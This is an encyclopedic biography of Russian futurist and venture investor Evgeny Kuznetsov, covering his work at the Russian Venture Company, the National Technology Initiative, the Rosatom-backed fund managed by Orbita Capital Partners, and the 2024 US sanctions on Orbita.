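# Evgeny Kuznetsov: Russian futurist, former RVC executive and venture investor

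## Education and career before the Russian Venture Company

Evgeny Borisovich Kuznetsov (Евгений Кузнецов, also spelled Eugeny; born 1970) is a Russian futurist and venture investor. He spent about seven years at the Russian Venture Company (RVC), which the state created to build a Russian venture capital market, and ran it for part of 2016. *Eugeny Kuznetsov*, a 2023 speaker biography from the Russian start-up conference Startup Village, lists him as head of the investment firm Orbita Capital Partners. The conference's 2025 version gives his firm as Digital Evolution Ventures. In November 2026, *Киборги и робовладельцы* ("Cyborgs and Robot-Owners"), an article in the magazine *Vokrug sveta*, introduced him as a futurist, an expert on innovation and a member of the expert council of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a body the Russian state founded. He told the magazine that he doubted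 AI would bring sudden change. Technology may break with the past quickly, he said, but society rebuilds itself more slowly, and a new economic and political order needs another 10 to 15 years. This judgement is more about institutions than about how AI systems work, so his experience of institutions is relevant to it. He came to the subject through election campaigns, public relations and a state fund, and none of his biographies lists a post in AI research or engineering.

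### RVC and the state's innovation programmes

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. The Russian government founded RVC in June 2006 because the country had very little venture capital. Seven years later, Nielsen (2013) wrote in *Q&A* that early-stage investment in innovative businesses in Russia was still in its infancy. She put RVC's charter capital at 30 billion roubles, then about $1 billion, and the state owned all of it.

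RVC worked mainly as a fund of funds, investing in companies through other funds. RVC and private investors each committed part of the money for a new fund, and a management firm chose the start-ups. In the first funds, which date from 2007 and 2008, RVC held 49%, or 1.47 billion roubles of a 3 billion rouble fund. This arrangement spares officials from having to choose companies, and it gives the private partners a reason to watch the manager, because they could lose their own money. By January 2013, according to Nielsen, the funds had backed 131 start-ups. By about the end of 2018, there were 26 funds with a total of 48.8 billion roubles. RVC's share was 26.6 billion, or roughly 55%, so public money had come to outweigh private money overall.

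RVC was supposed to make a profit, but also to train start-up investors and build the informal networks through which they find one another. Igor Agamirzyan, who became its general director in 2009, told Nielsen that the mission was "the creation of an independent system of venture capital". This required conferences, training, press coverage and a good deal of persuasion, which is how someone with Kuznetsov's background could have a senior job at an investment company.

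RVC was one of several "development institutions", the Russian term for state bodies that promote innovation by working through the market. Rusnano, founded in 2007, invested in nanotechnology directly and through funds. Skolkovo, which President Dmitry Medvedev announced in November 2009, was planned as a Russian Silicon Valley on the western edge of Moscow, with its own tax and legal rules for start-ups registered there. All of them were created out of concern that the federal budget depended too heavily on oil, gas and other raw materials.

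President Vladimir Putin proposed the National Technology Initiative (NTI) in December 2014 as a programme to build Russian companies that could lead in technology markets expected to take shape over the following 15 to 20 years. Planners gave each market a name and a "roadmap". Aeronet covered pilotless aircraft, Autonet covered self-driving road transport, and Neuronet covered links between brains and machines. From 2016 RVC was the programme's project office and handled its money, expert reviews and paperwork. By December 2018 NTI projects had received 15.6 billion roubles, of which 8.7 billion was state subsidy. According to his biographies, Kuznetsov was one of the people who started the programme.

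Kuznetsov has judged the development institutions fairly harshly. A year after he announced that he was leaving RVC, Kuznetsov (2018), in *Отставание для нас — это скрепа* (roughly, "Lagging Behind Is One of the Bonds That Hold Us Together"), compared RVC, Rusnano and Skolkovo to the "regiments of the new order", the European-style troops that seventeenth-century tsars raised alongside their old army. He argued that the modernisation of 2010 was too limited, because Russia needed free enterprise and as much decentralisation as possible but got a few new institutions inside an old system. By his account, large companies then realised that innovation could threaten their business and raised barriers against newcomers, and many of the entrepreneurs left the country.

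His main evidence is the history of corporate venture funds, through which big companies invest in start-ups. He wrote that the presidential administration instructed the large state companies to create such funds in 2011, and nearly all of them responded with formal excuses. A second attempt in 2017 went better, but only in some places. He contrasted this with the United States, where corporate funds lost all their money for the first ten years and later grew to a quarter of the venture economy. He saw the early losses as necessary for learning new rules. Because Russian industry would not accept such losses, the development institutions became its main point of contact with innovation, and innovators ended up in an artificial world of their own.

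This account is useful because it comes from an insider, but it is also convenient for him. It places most of the blame on the large companies and little on the institutions, one of which he had helped to manage. He named no company that refused and gave no figures. Two years later, in *Типичный русский инвестор* ("The Typical Russian Investor"), Kuznetsov (2020) credited the institutions with one achievement, the first loosening of regulation, but held that innovation could not live on hothouse conditions alone. In 2018 the government approved plans to remove legal barriers in seven of the NTI's markets, which gives some support to his crediting the institutions, although the plans did not themselves remove the barriers.

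### Leningrad, university and election campaigns

Essentially the only source for Kuznetsov's life before 2009 is a short biography, credited to the website 2035.media, at the end of his 2018 essay. His date of birth, his university and every post described below come from it. He probably provided the text himself, or at least the facts in it. The conference biographies also suggest that he supplies his own. Startup Village's undated *Eugeny Kuznetsov* shares whole paragraphs with the later versions, as happens when a speaker sends organisers the same text each year, and Eventible's *Eugeny Kuznetsov*, from a directory of speakers, is in the first person. Most of the facts are modest and easy to believe, but no independent record of the early posts has been found, and the biographies are not always careful with dates. They disagree, for instance, about the month in 2016 when he became acting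 head of RVC.

Kuznetsov was born on 6 August 1970 in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, and graduated from St Petersburg State University. The biography gives neither his faculty nor his graduation year. Judging by his age, he probably finished in the early 1990s, around the time the university dropped the name Leningrad State University. The Startup Village biographies omit his education, and Eventible lists only an executive programme in innovation under degrees. His subject would be useful background to his later work devising forecasting methods, but there is currently no way to tell what he studied.

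Kuznetsov first worked in politics. He analysed political developments, ran sociological surveys and, in the biography's phrase, "was responsible for campaigns" in federal and regional elections. The biography gives no dates for this work, but the order of the text places it before 2001. In *When the horse dies, get off*, a history of Russian political consultants, Pertsev (2025) recalls that people in the 1990s saw them as kingmakers who could sway voters and win elections, which were still competitive. The consultants helped bring Putin to power and designed the campaign for United Russia, now the ruling party.

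Kuznetsov's exact role in political campaigns is unclear. The biography names no candidate, party, region or result, and "responsible for campaigns" could mean running a headquarters or handling one part of a campaign that someone else ran. A campaign consultant uses surveys to find out what voters want or fear, chooses a message that responds to it, and learns on election day whether the message worked. Someone who does this for several years gets used to thinking about large groups of people, their moods and the slogans that move them.

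That habit shows in how he later told the history of the period. In the 2018 essay Kuznetsov recalled the start of a twenty-year cycle in 1998 and 1999. He dated it by a political slogan, the "fair distribution of resource rent", where an economist might have used the oil price or the default of 1998. Resource rent is the income from oil, gas and minerals beyond the cost of extracting them. At the time, he wrote, it seemed that Russia only had to share out this income efficiently. By his account, people close to power fought over property from 1999 to 2007 in order to control the rent, while private business filled the remaining niches and did rather well. In 2004 a large part of the rent began to go into stabilisation funds; consumption kept growing, but investment in capital slowed. In his view, the financial crisis of 2007–2009 should have sobered the country but instead led it to protect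 the comfort of its elites.

### The forecasting methods

The same biography credits him with several forecasting methods of his own, both socio-political and technological. Given his current work, this is the most interesting claim about his early career, but it is also the least supported. No paper, manual or worked example describing the methods has turned up, nor has any list of forecasts with their outcomes. Startup Village adds that he specialised in the "methodology" of long-term forecasting at RVC, but does not describe it either. It is therefore unclear whether the early methods were statistical models built on his surveys, structured ways of questioning experts, or rules of thumb that had worked for him in campaigns.

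In 2018 Kuznetsov gave a long public forecast that shows how he reasons. He argued that Russia repeatedly falls behind in "practices", his term for the ways a society organises production and government, and then catches up in a rush. If the world takes 100 years to complete a cycle of modernisation, he said, Russia sleeps for 70 of them, fights for 20 and catches up in ten, though he admitted that this was a great simplification. He explained that the countries that go first make mistakes and spend more effort than necessary, so a latecomer can copy what worked. But the latecomer enters the new era with poor habits and may suffer social catastrophe as a result, as Russia did when it industrialised. He then said where the present fits in this pattern and gave a date for what would follow.

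This led to two forecasts. The first was that Russia, which had moved from denial to anger in the five stages of accepting the inevitable, would need about two more years to admit that its resource model was dead. The second was that over the next ten years the elites would see the need for reform when they discovered that an army of people could not stand against an army of robots, since military shocks had forced reform on Russia before, notably under Peter the Great.

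The first forecast can be partly checked. By November 2020, when the two years had passed, Kuznetsov was describing an exhausted model and a crisis of trust in the innovation business, and he called the current phase of Russian entrepreneurship the least favourable of three. He had been right that things would get worse, but he had forecast that the country would admit it, and his own complaint as a venture investor does not amount to that. The forecast about the army runs to 2028.

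Neither forecast came with a probability, and the essay has no rule for deciding what would count as a miss. Its argument relies on historical analogy, which is often suggestive and difficult to test. He reasoned similarly in his 2026 remarks to *Vokrug sveta*, saying that the wheel, farming and the internet each changed society deeply without changing human nature, and that AI should do the same within 10 to 15 years. He may well have used stricter methods for election forecasts in the 1990s, since those cover only months and can be checked against the results.

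### From policy research to public relations and science, 2001–2009

From 2001 to 2002 Kuznetsov worked at the Centre for Strategic Research "North-West", a research foundation, where he carried out strategic studies and drew up expert recommendations on social and economic questions. The readers of such work are officials who want options they can act on. He probably learned to write for the state there, a skill he would later need at RVC. The biography mentions no particular study, so his share in the foundation's output is unknown.

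In 2002 Kuznetsov moved to Imageland Edelman, an international public relations agency. He designed campaigns for corporate clients that combined several kinds of publicity, and he continued some of his earlier line of work through nationwide social and political campaigns. The biography gives no reason for the move, but it took him towards business at a good time. Pertsev recounts that the political system the consultants had helped to build increased its control over elections and then had little use for them. The agency could give Kuznetsov experience of selling an idea to several audiences at once on behalf of a paying client.

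In 2006 Kuznetsov and the sociologist Simon Kordonsky created a foundation to support the development of science, education and medicine. According to the biography, he "came into science and medicine" that year, but he came as an organiser, and there is no sign that he did research of his own. None of his biographies lists the foundation's budget, donors or projects. At Eventible he refers to "vast experience in the academic field", and the foundation is the closest match among his listed posts before 2009. The most likely benefit to him was getting to know scientists and their difficulties in finding money, but this is only an inference from the kind of work.

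In 2009 he took charge of a committee at the Russian branch of the International Association of Business Communicators, a professional body for corporate communications. The committee dealt with relations with the scientific community, so the post drew on his experience in both publicity and science. It is unclear how large or active the committee was. Before the end of the year he joined RVC as director of its development and communications department. His record suited that job well, though it did not include choosing companies to invest in or managing a fund.

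## Posts and work at the Russian Venture Company, 2009–2017

Kuznetsov joined RVC at the end of 2009 to run its publicity and was its temporary head in 2016. Most dates in the table below come from the biography at the end of his 2018 essay. The second and sixth rows are based on the titles he used at the time.

| From | Post at RVC |
|---|---|
| Late 2009 | Director of the development and communications department |
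| By 2011 | Director of the strategic communications department |
| April 2014 | Deputy CEO and head of the project office |
| December 2015 | Deputy CEO and programme director |
| July 2016 | Acting CEO, until December |
| By early 2017 | Deputy CEO and programme director again |
| March 2017 | Announced that he was leaving |

Kuznetsov almost certainly became acting CEO in July 2016, although the later of his two Startup Village biographies gives the date as April. The Moscow university HSE, which made Igor Agamirzyan a vice-president after he left RVC, dates his term as CEO from April 2009 to June 2016, and RVC would not have needed an acting CEO while he was still in office. The April date looks like an editing slip. The 2023 Startup Village biography lists Kuznetsov's December 2015 promotion and omits the acting post. The later version replaces the promotion with the acting post, just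 after a sentence beginning "From April 2014", and the month may have come from there.

His seat on the board is harder to date. His biographies first mention the management board in April 2014, but on slides from 2011, *Technological and Social Challenges as a Basis for New Mindset*, he signed himself "Board member, Strategy and Communication Director". RVC had a board of directors, which supervised the company, and a management board made up of its executives. He probably meant the management board, since HSE likewise calls Agamirzyan "chairman of the board" without saying which one. If so, he had joined it by 2011, earlier than his biographies suggest. The slides are weak evidence, but they date from the time, and he had little reason to invent a seat that his colleagues could check.

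Alexander Povalko succeeded Kuznetsov as head of RVC, probably in December 2016, when Kuznetsov's acting term ended. Kuznetsov returned to his previous post, which he listed as his affiliation in an article in the first 2017 issue of the journal *Мир новой экономики* ("The World of the New Economy"). By March he had announced his departure. Neither his biographies nor his later essays give a reason. Deputies often leave soon after someone else gets the job they have been doing, and that may be the whole explanation. Three years after Kuznetsov left, Henni (2020) reported in *The Moscow Times* that Povalko was under arrest in an investigation into suspected misuse of RVC money, and that the company was confident of his innocence.

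### Skills and money

His biographies describe his work at RVC as building an "ecosystem", meaning the people, services and habits a start-up needs. They mention entrepreneurship, universities, technology transfer and public trust in innovation, but not choosing funds or companies, although as acting CEO he must have had some responsibility for those choices too.

He explained the thinking behind this work in *Дело не в деньгах* ("It Is Not About the Money"), an interview in the November 2013 issue of the economics journal *ECO*. Kuznetsov said the original planners had assumed that Russia mainly lacked money, but once there was enough, that turned out not to be the problem. Investors had almost $7 billion of venture capital available and had put only $1 billion into deals. He gave the normal ratio elsewhere as three or four to one, so by his reckoning Russia had about twice as much money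 as it could absorb. Most projects that came to RVC were loose ideas, reinventions of existing things or products nobody needed. He concluded that Russia lacked people who knew how to turn an idea into a product.

The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Venture funds usually invest over several years, so a fund that has just raised its money will have spent little of it, however good the projects are. The Russian market had roughly tripled between 2010 and 2012, so much of its money was new. Investors may also hold back because they distrust the courts or see no later buyer for the company. Any of these causes could produce the same ratio as a shortage of skill.

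Kuznetsov narrowed the claim when the interviewer pressed him. He said the surplus was for companies that already existed and had begun to grow. There were gaps at the earliest stage, where the sums are small but the money must be "very smart", and at the end, where a fund needs a large company to buy its stake. He attributed both gaps mainly to a lack of competence. A month later, the Russian software association RUSSOFT reported in *RVC sets up new funds, bets on increase in private venture investing* (2013) that RVC was drafting a strategy for about $550 million of new funds by the end of 2016. This plan is compatible with Kuznetsov's view if the new funds were meant to fill the gaps he described, but RVC as a whole had clearly not given up on supplying capital.

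His best evidence came from a contest for technology business plans. Since 2010 the number of teams entering had grown from 600–700 to 1,500. Over two years the winners attracted $25 million, more than RVC's seed fund (for the youngest companies) had invested in the same period. This suggests that a contest with training could bring in private money at a lower cost to the state than direct investment. But the judges had picked the strongest teams, some of which would probably have found investors anyway.

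RVC also recruited mentors, experienced business people who advise founders. In 2012 there were 50 to 70 of them for the Moscow projects, and a year later more than 100. Kuznetsov admitted the country needed tens of thousands, but thought the number was snowballing. RVC set up two training programmes for university rectors in 2013 and took the rectors to MIT and Cambridge. Kuznetsov wanted them to see a university as a service to companies and to professors with a business idea, and he said this change had begun at many universities.

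He was especially firm about who should run a start-up. In the United States and western Europe, he said, investors usually move the inventor aside at the first round of funding and hire a manager from the industry. He called the Russian assumption that a good scientist would also be a good director "the main killer of Russian start-ups". RVC and the recruitment firm Ward Howell had approached 1,500 people in a survey, and 900 replied. He took the response as a sign of great interest among senior managers, some of whom would work for a start-up for nothing. However, he gave no figure for managers who had actually moved, which is a much bigger commitment than answering a survey.

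In 2013 RVC moved from contests to a larger programme, GenerationS, an accelerator that gives selected start-ups several months of intensive help. It drew more than 2,560 applications in 2015, 1.4 times as many as the year before, according to RUSSOFT's *RVC publishes its Annual Report 2015* (2016). Kuznetsov's 2017 article gives 4,200 for 2016 and puts total investment in the accelerator's graduates at 1.13 billion roubles. The growth in applications shows that RVC was good at attracting attention, which was Kuznetsov's professional field. The investment is a better test of the companies, and it is small compared with the 17.5 billion roubles that RVC's funds had approved for their own portfolios.

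### The National Technology Initiative and the National Report

The biographies call Kuznetsov "one of the initiators and leaders" of the NTI "from its early formation". His post as head of a "project office" from April 2014 does not confirm this, because Putin proposed the NTI only in December 2014 and the prime minister made RVC its project office in 2015. Kuznetsov's office must therefore have begun as something else. It may have been the project centre that Startup Village mentions, which carried out the prime minister's instructions on innovation.

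RVC's own part is well documented. In 2015 it developed a method for drawing up the road maps for the future markets and gave the teams writing them administrative and expert support. RUSSOFT reported that the first four, Aeronet, Autonet, Neuronet and Marinet (for shipping), were ready for the government to adopt by the end of the year. In 2016, when Kuznetsov was acting CEO for half the year, a presidential council approved six road maps and 11 projects seeking federal subsidies. As a deputy CEO he was in a position to shape this work. It is plausible that he helped to start the programme before RVC took it on, but only his own biographies support this.

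In his 2017 article, Kuznetsov wrote that the programme would identify emerging markets, find entrepreneurs who wanted to lead in them, then remove the barriers in their way and find them resources. He also hoped it would connect the state's scattered support schemes. Companies in RVC's biotechnology funds, for instance, had received more money from a separate state programme for the drugs industry than from the funds. Start-ups that knew how to deal with the ministries could benefit from this arrangement, but he wanted one set of tools to support a company from a raw idea to a large business. He wrote that the state would have to plan for the long term and keep its commitments, and that it did not yet know how to think that far ahead.

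In 2015 he also led the group that wrote the first National Report on Innovation in Russia, which reviewed the country's innovation policy and made proposals to the government. No copy of it has been found, and his biographies do not summarise its findings. The third report in the series, *Национальный доклад об инновациях в России 2017* (2017), said that positions from the earlier reports had been incorporated into measures to encourage innovation. It also asked experts to rate how far the government had acted on the proposals of 2015 and 2016, with "nothing done" as the lowest grade.

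The 2017 article covers the same subject and is the nearest guide to his analysis. It describes a table of 75 indicators that RVC had developed to compare Russia with other countries. One side of the table follows an invention from the laboratory to wide use; the other runs from general conditions, through funding and demand, to results. The purpose was to find the bottlenecks that held back everything after them. Russia did well at the start of the process, with about as many researchers per head as Germany or South Korea and reasonable state spending on science. It then fell far behind. Against 15 comparable countries, Kuznetsov gave these gaps:

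| Indicator | Times lower in Russia |
|---|---|
| Patents | 37 |
| Patent applications | 29 |
| Ratio of private to state money in venture capital | 11 |
| Volume of venture investment | 8 |
| Number of start-ups | 7 |
| Exports of innovative products, as a share of GDP | 5 |

The table fits part of his 2013 argument, since the country paid for research and got few products. The third and fourth rows fit it less well. If private investors put in so little compared with the state, private money was scarce, or investors were at least unwilling to commit it, and better training for founders would not by itself have changed that.

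### From missing skills to raised barriers

In the *ECO* interview, Kuznetsov also said that when he began this work three years earlier, he had expected it to take about ten years, but he now felt it was going much faster. Later events did not bear this out, though he had some reason for optimism. By the beginning of 2013, according to his own later article, Russia ranked second in Europe and fifth in the world for venture funds and investment. Then growth slowed. RVC's report for 2015 already described a market that was shrinking significantly, and in early 2017 Kuznetsov wrote that half of it had disappeared. The contests and mentor networks he saw in his work had kept growing, but they did not reflect the market as a whole.

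RVC's own plans suffered too. It had wanted to have 25 funds by the end of 2016, but Kuznetsov counted 21. Together they held 32.3 billion roubles, or a little over $500 million after the fall in the rouble, compared with the planned $1.4 billion.

In the 2017 article he still held that Russia had ideas and money but lacked the skill to turn them into profitable technology. He now also blamed a lack of customers. Large companies buy 98% of the start-ups that venture investors back, he wrote, but only 7–9% of large Russian companies were engaged in innovation, compared with at least 40–50% in western Europe. Another cause he added was the state's fear of losing money. A venture fund expects most of its companies to fail or break even, and one success in ten to pay for the rest. An official who put state money into such a risk could face a criminal case, so the state left the riskiest investments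 to private investors, who eventually gave up. He called state money "toxic" when it brought inspections and little practical help.

He illustrated the point with a Russian-Chinese meeting he had attended some years before. The head of the Russian delegation talked about state companies, state investment and state development institutions. His Chinese counterpart replied that China had abolished more than 600 administrative barriers, and the Russian side made no comment.

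In his 2018 essay, Kuznetsov shifted the blame again, this time to large companies and the barriers they raised, and wrote that it was impossible to compete with them for large contracts. This is hard to reconcile with his 2013 interview in *ECO*. When the interviewer suggested that companies such as Gazprom and Rosneft bought Western technology and overlooked Russian suppliers, Kuznetsov answered that the suppliers' main problem was less the lack of a market than a lack of business skill, and that they could form alliances big enough to win the contracts.

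His two accounts of corporate venture funds differ in the same way. In the essay, he wrote that nearly all the state companies refused the 2011 request to create them. In 2013, he had told *ECO* that 12 companies were working with RVC on setting up such funds and that 10 to 15 were actively learning about innovation. Perhaps those companies attended the meetings but never created a fund, or he may have been too kind to them while he needed their cooperation. Either way, he had reason to be more optimistic as an RVC director than after he left.

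Kuznetsov had made part of his later argument before he left RVC, though. In his 2011 slides, he wrote that consumption in Russia depended more on income from natural resources than on work, and that the most active groups in society wanted to keep that income rather than develop anything. He noted how little people trusted one another and how easily the talented could emigrate, and he called for a new social contract and lower barriers to initiative. He did not accuse particular companies in the slides. So he had seen the political obstacle by then, and his emphasis on skills in 2013 was partly a choice to talk about what RVC could change.

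Kuznetsov's 2017 explanation is the best supported of those he gave. It includes figures for the shortage of customers and a mechanism for the retreat of private investors, and he published it while he still worked for the state. The 2018 version has no such support, and it omits the sanctions and the fall in the oil price of 2014, which hit the Russian economy just as the venture market was shrinking. By 2020, as head of Orbita, he was criticizing private investors as well.

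The essay ends its discussion of innovation with what reads as a comment on Kuznetsov's last project at RVC. He wrote that Russia needed an "ethical initiative" more than a technological one. He compared it to the Reformation, whose fierce arguments had worn away old institutions and replaced them with new ones. He saw no elite in Russia that would accept a lower standard of living for such a change.

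## Orbita Capital Partners and Digital Evolution Ventures

Kuznetsov announced his departure from RVC in March 2017. Orbita Capital Partners, the firm he went on to run, was registered on 18 April 2018, according to *Orbita Capital Partnerz OOO* (2025), a company profile by the business-data service EMIS. Apart from his speaking and writing, no record was found of what he did in the 13 months between. He may have spent part of that time in talks with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, because Orbita was managing Rosatom's new venture fund within seven weeks of registering, and a new firm rarely wins a contract of that size so quickly without earlier discussions.

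Rosatom was looking for help with start-ups at the time. *Rosatom and state funding firm join for innovation* (World Nuclear News, 2017) reported that it signed a cooperation agreement with RVC in March 2017, though nothing ties Kuznetsov to the agreement. That summer Putin urged the largest state corporations to set up venture funds. In October Rosatom announced that it would put 6 billion roubles, a little over $100 million, into its own fund, according to *Rosatom to launch $100 million venture fund* on EWDN, a news site covering Russian technology business. Kuznetsov was an obvious candidate to manage the fund because he knew both start-ups and state companies.

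### A private firm with Rosatom's money

Rosatom launched the fund in June 2018 under the name Digital Evolution Ventures. It promised up to 3 billion roubles (about $47 million), half of what it had announced eight months earlier. Rosatom Newsletter's *Financing innovations* (2018) described the fund as an investment partnership, a contract under which investors pool their money and one partner manages it. Rosatom chose this form to attract outside investors and hoped they would double or triple the total.

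Orbita became the managing partner under an agreement of 4 June 2018, according to OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and companies that also draws on the Russian company register. It lists Kuznetsov as Orbita's general director and 50% owner, and Pavel Vyacheslavovich Sorokin as owner of the other half. A 2023 Startup Village biography calls Kuznetsov both "founder" and "co-founder" of Orbita. The equal split fits "co-founder" better, but the ownership data are undated, so Sorokin could have joined later. No account of Sorokin's role in the business has been found.

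Kuznetsov was now a private fund manager, but most, and possibly all, of the money he managed still came from the state. To be chosen, companies had to be growing fast, have a chance of expanding worldwide and fit Rosatom's main lines of development. Neftegaz.RU's *Rosatom announced launching a venture fund* lists the areas as artificial intelligence and other digital tools, renewable and smart energy, 3D printing and new materials, and systems for smart cities. A week after the launch, Kuznetsov told the state news agency TASS that Orbita was already looking at more than 20 companies, including makers of fuel cells and transport systems. "Our task is to diversify the business," he said, referring to Rosatom's business.

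He also hoped to combine the state's tools with those of large companies, an aim he had brought from RVC. In EWDN's *Rosatom launches new venture fund*, he mentioned the NTI and Skolkovo as programmes the fund could work with. His 2018 essay, published at about the time Orbita was founded, rated the state companies' venture funds of 2017 above their first attempt. He may have been right, but he had an interest in the second attempt's success because it had brought Orbita its main client.

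Rosatom's contract with Orbita runs for ten years, according to Rosatom Newsletter's *Images for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Orbita was to invest for the first five years and spend the next five managing the companies and selling its stakes. By January 2021 Rosatom had contributed 3 billion roubles and, according to the newsletter, another investor was soon to add the same amount. No confirmation of this second contribution has been found.

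### The companies Orbita backed

The fund had invested in 13 projects by January 2021. Four companies can be named, all Russian. OpenSanctions lists the stakes given below, again without dates. The sums cover all the investors in each deal.

| Company | Product | Reported investment | Orbita's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellogic | Botkin.AI, software that analyses medical scans | 100 million roubles in 2019, 160 million in 2020 | 9.05% or 16.69% |
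| AlphaOpen | Software for running building systems | 130 million roubles, possibly more | 16.69% |
| Titan Power Solution | Energy storage based on supercapacitors | 60 million roubles | 18.75% |
| Halsa | Not found | Not found | 1.77% |

Orbita holds these stakes as the fund's managing partner, so Kuznetsov and Sorokin presumably do not own them personally. The two figures for Intellogic may be from different dates.

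Rosatom Newsletter reported that before Botkin.AI received funding, Intellogic ran its software on 1,500 chest scans from one Russian region, 50 of them from patients known to have cancer. The software found signs of cancer in 66, and doctors then confirmed the disease in 16 patients whom they had previously missed. Kuznetsov said the test was a condition of the investment and had proved the technology viable. Requiring a start-up to pass a practical test before it gets any money is sensible, and much stricter than judging a business plan.

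The result looks almost too good, because if the 66 scans included all 50 known cases, the software raised no false alarms and missed no known cancer. EWDN's *Russian startup Botkin.AI attracts $1.5 million to better diagnose cancer* put its accuracy at 95%, which would mean about 75 errors in 1,500 scans if accuracy means the share of scans read correctly. Neither account mentions re-examining the remaining patients, so the number of cancers that both the doctors and the software missed is unknown.

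Orbita took part in Intellogic's 2019 round and again in December 2020, according to RUSSOFT's *Russian startup attracts $1.2 million to develop AI-powered diagnostics* (2020). The dollar figure in that title is too low; ICT.Moscow's *Botkin.AI raised $2.1 million for further development and international expansion* (2020) has the right conversion. Rosatom Newsletter reported that Intellogic's revenue had grown tenfold in a year, but gave no starting figure. Two of the other investors were funds backed by RVC, so Kuznetsov was still investing alongside his former employer's money.

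AlphaOpen was a much safer investment. According to EWDN's *Smart city solution developer to receive up to $3.4 million*, it was founded in 2010 and made a profit of 51 million roubles on revenue of 224 million in 2019. It was already working with a Rosatom subsidiary on several large projects. Kuznetsov told the trade news site Comnews in October 2020 that he had followed the company for many years and that this was Orbita's first investment in smart-city technology. VEB Ventures, a fund of the state development corporation VEB.RF, co-invested. Comnews reported that each fund had put in 130 million roubles, which is probably too high, since EWDN gave that amount as the first instalment of up to 260 million and Rosatom Newsletter later gave it as the joint total.

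Kuznetsov saw room for growth because few buildings had such systems yet. Maksim Garusev, strategy director at the IT company Technoserv, was more pessimistic in the same article. He said that smart cities built as showcases had not paid for themselves and that there was no clear demand from customers able to pay. Kuznetsov had made a similar point about Russian innovation in 2017, blaming a lack of customers. Rosatom could partly solve this problem for AlphaOpen by using the software itself.

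Investor directories make the firm sound larger. Capboard's *Orbita Capital* describes a Moscow company founded in 2018 that invests $1–3 million at a time, and StartHere's *Orbita Capital* says it looks for companies in Russia, the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom. This is probably Kuznetsov's firm, because the city and year match the register and the Russian press also shortens its name to Orbita Capital, although the office address is different. Kuznetsov told EWDN in 2018 that the fund could invest abroad, but no foreign deal has been confirmed. The $1–3 million figure also looks high, since three funds together put 60 million roubles, less than $1 million, into Titan Power Solution.

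No figures for the fund's returns have been found, nor any report of a profitable sale. Revenue growth is encouraging at an early stage, but a venture fund earns its profit when it sells its stakes.

### His diagnosis of the Russian market in 2020

In November 2020, a month after the AlphaOpen deal, Kuznetsov told the publication *Platforma* that the current phase of Russian entrepreneurship was the worst of three. He said the risks of the 1990s were enormous but brought rewards. For about 15 years from 2000, he said, it was fairly easy to start a business, and international companies entering Russia were eager to buy one. He said the slowdown began in 2015 and blamed it largely on the state's growing control of the economy, which had made entrepreneurs pessimistic.

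As in 2013, he denied that Russia was short of money. This time he complained that private investors and family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families, did not want to entrust their money to a fund. He said they bought shares in start-ups directly and then interfered in running them. He said the typical Russian investor collects businesses for himself or his children, and he compared an innovative business to a wild animal that does not breed in captivity.

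He probably knew this problem firsthand. Rosatom had wanted outside investors to multiply its fund, and two and a half years later the second investor had still not joined. That makes his account useful, but he also had a financial interest in the matter, since fund managers earn their living from investors who hand over their money and leave the decisions to them. He gave no figures on how often investors interfered or how their companies fared. Investors who doubt that a court would protect a minority shareholder also have good reason to watch the business closely.

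His criticism of state money is more convincing because he explained how it causes harm. In other countries, he said, the state takes more risk than private investors at the earliest stage and asks only that founders spend the money on the work. The only Russian state body he knew of that did this was the Bortnik Fund, which gives grants to small innovative companies. The others wanted their money back, so they looked for stable projects or tried to control everything. A founder who failed honestly could still face inspectors and punishment, and people made decisions with the Accounts Chamber, the state auditor, in mind. The criminal investigation of Povalko, his successor at RVC, suggests the fear was reasonable. AlphaOpen, a profitable ten-year-old company, was itself the kind of stable project he said state bodies preferred.

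He also worried about large companies. He compared Russia to the South Korea of 20 or 30 years earlier, when the chaebols, its family-run conglomerates, pushed small firms into partnerships that left them no chance of becoming more than suppliers. He said Samsung had changed only after years of work on its culture, including a ban on ties and a humanities education for engineers and managers. Russian companies, he said, were changing in the same way, but very slowly. This criticism is also relevant to his own fund, Orbita. Rosatom was interested in Titan Power Solution as a supplier for wind turbines and in AlphaOpen as an addition to its smart-city services. Orbita could offer start-ups a large customer, which he considered more valuable than money, but they risked becoming dependent on it.

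The result, in his account, was mass emigration. He said the Russian community in Silicon Valley had grown sharply in five years. Founders from the regions moved to Moscow while many of Moscow's own left for the West, so the number in the capital stayed roughly the same and never reached a critical mass. He had hoped that successful founders would start more companies and pass on their experience, but the most successful were the ones trying to leave. The interview has no emigration figures, so the scale is uncertain, but the loss he describes would be serious even if the numbers were small, because replacing a founder who has already built and sold a company takes many years, much longer than training a new one.

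Discussing the development institutions in the interview, Kuznetsov admitted that he had long argued for "greenhouses", places where the state could create a good climate even if it could not change the climate of the whole country. Skolkovo had shown him the limits of this idea, because the shelter it gave companies did not help them reach customers. He added that companies raised entirely on state support stopped learning how to compete and came back for larger sums, while the state felt responsible for them because it had already spent so much. In his 2018 essay he had mainly blamed large companies for the artificial world in which innovators lived, but he now accepted that he had argued for building it.

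Later in the interview, he still wanted some form of greenhouse for the most vulnerable businesses, or services to help them compete abroad. He could not decide whether the institutions should first help start-ups find customers or clean up corrupt and opaque tenders, and thought both were necessary. He saw a few good signs, such as new rules for drones, cell biotechnology and selling surplus solar power to the grid. He said a new wave of companies might follow if the atmosphere improved over several years.

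### Sanctions and the change of name

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine 15 months later. The United States sanctioned Orbita on 23 February 2024, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Expansive New Russia Sanctions, Export Controls Issued on Second Anniversary* (2024). Orbita was one of five Russian investment firms and funds on a list of almost 300 targets. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *On Second Anniversary of Russia’s Further Invasion of Ukraine* described it as "a fund management company" and gave its work in Russia's financial sector as the legal ground for the sanctions. The entry does not name Kuznetsov. The sanctions froze any property Orbita had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with it, which would have ended any plans to invest there.

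Kuznetsov's Startup Village biography listed Orbita in 2023 and Digital Evolution Ventures in 2025. Digital Evolution Ventures was the name of the Rosatom fund that Orbita had managed since 2018, so he most likely started using the fund's name instead of its manager's, rather than moving to a new company. The sanctions came between the two biographies and would be an understandable reason to drop Orbita's name, but no explanation from him could be found.

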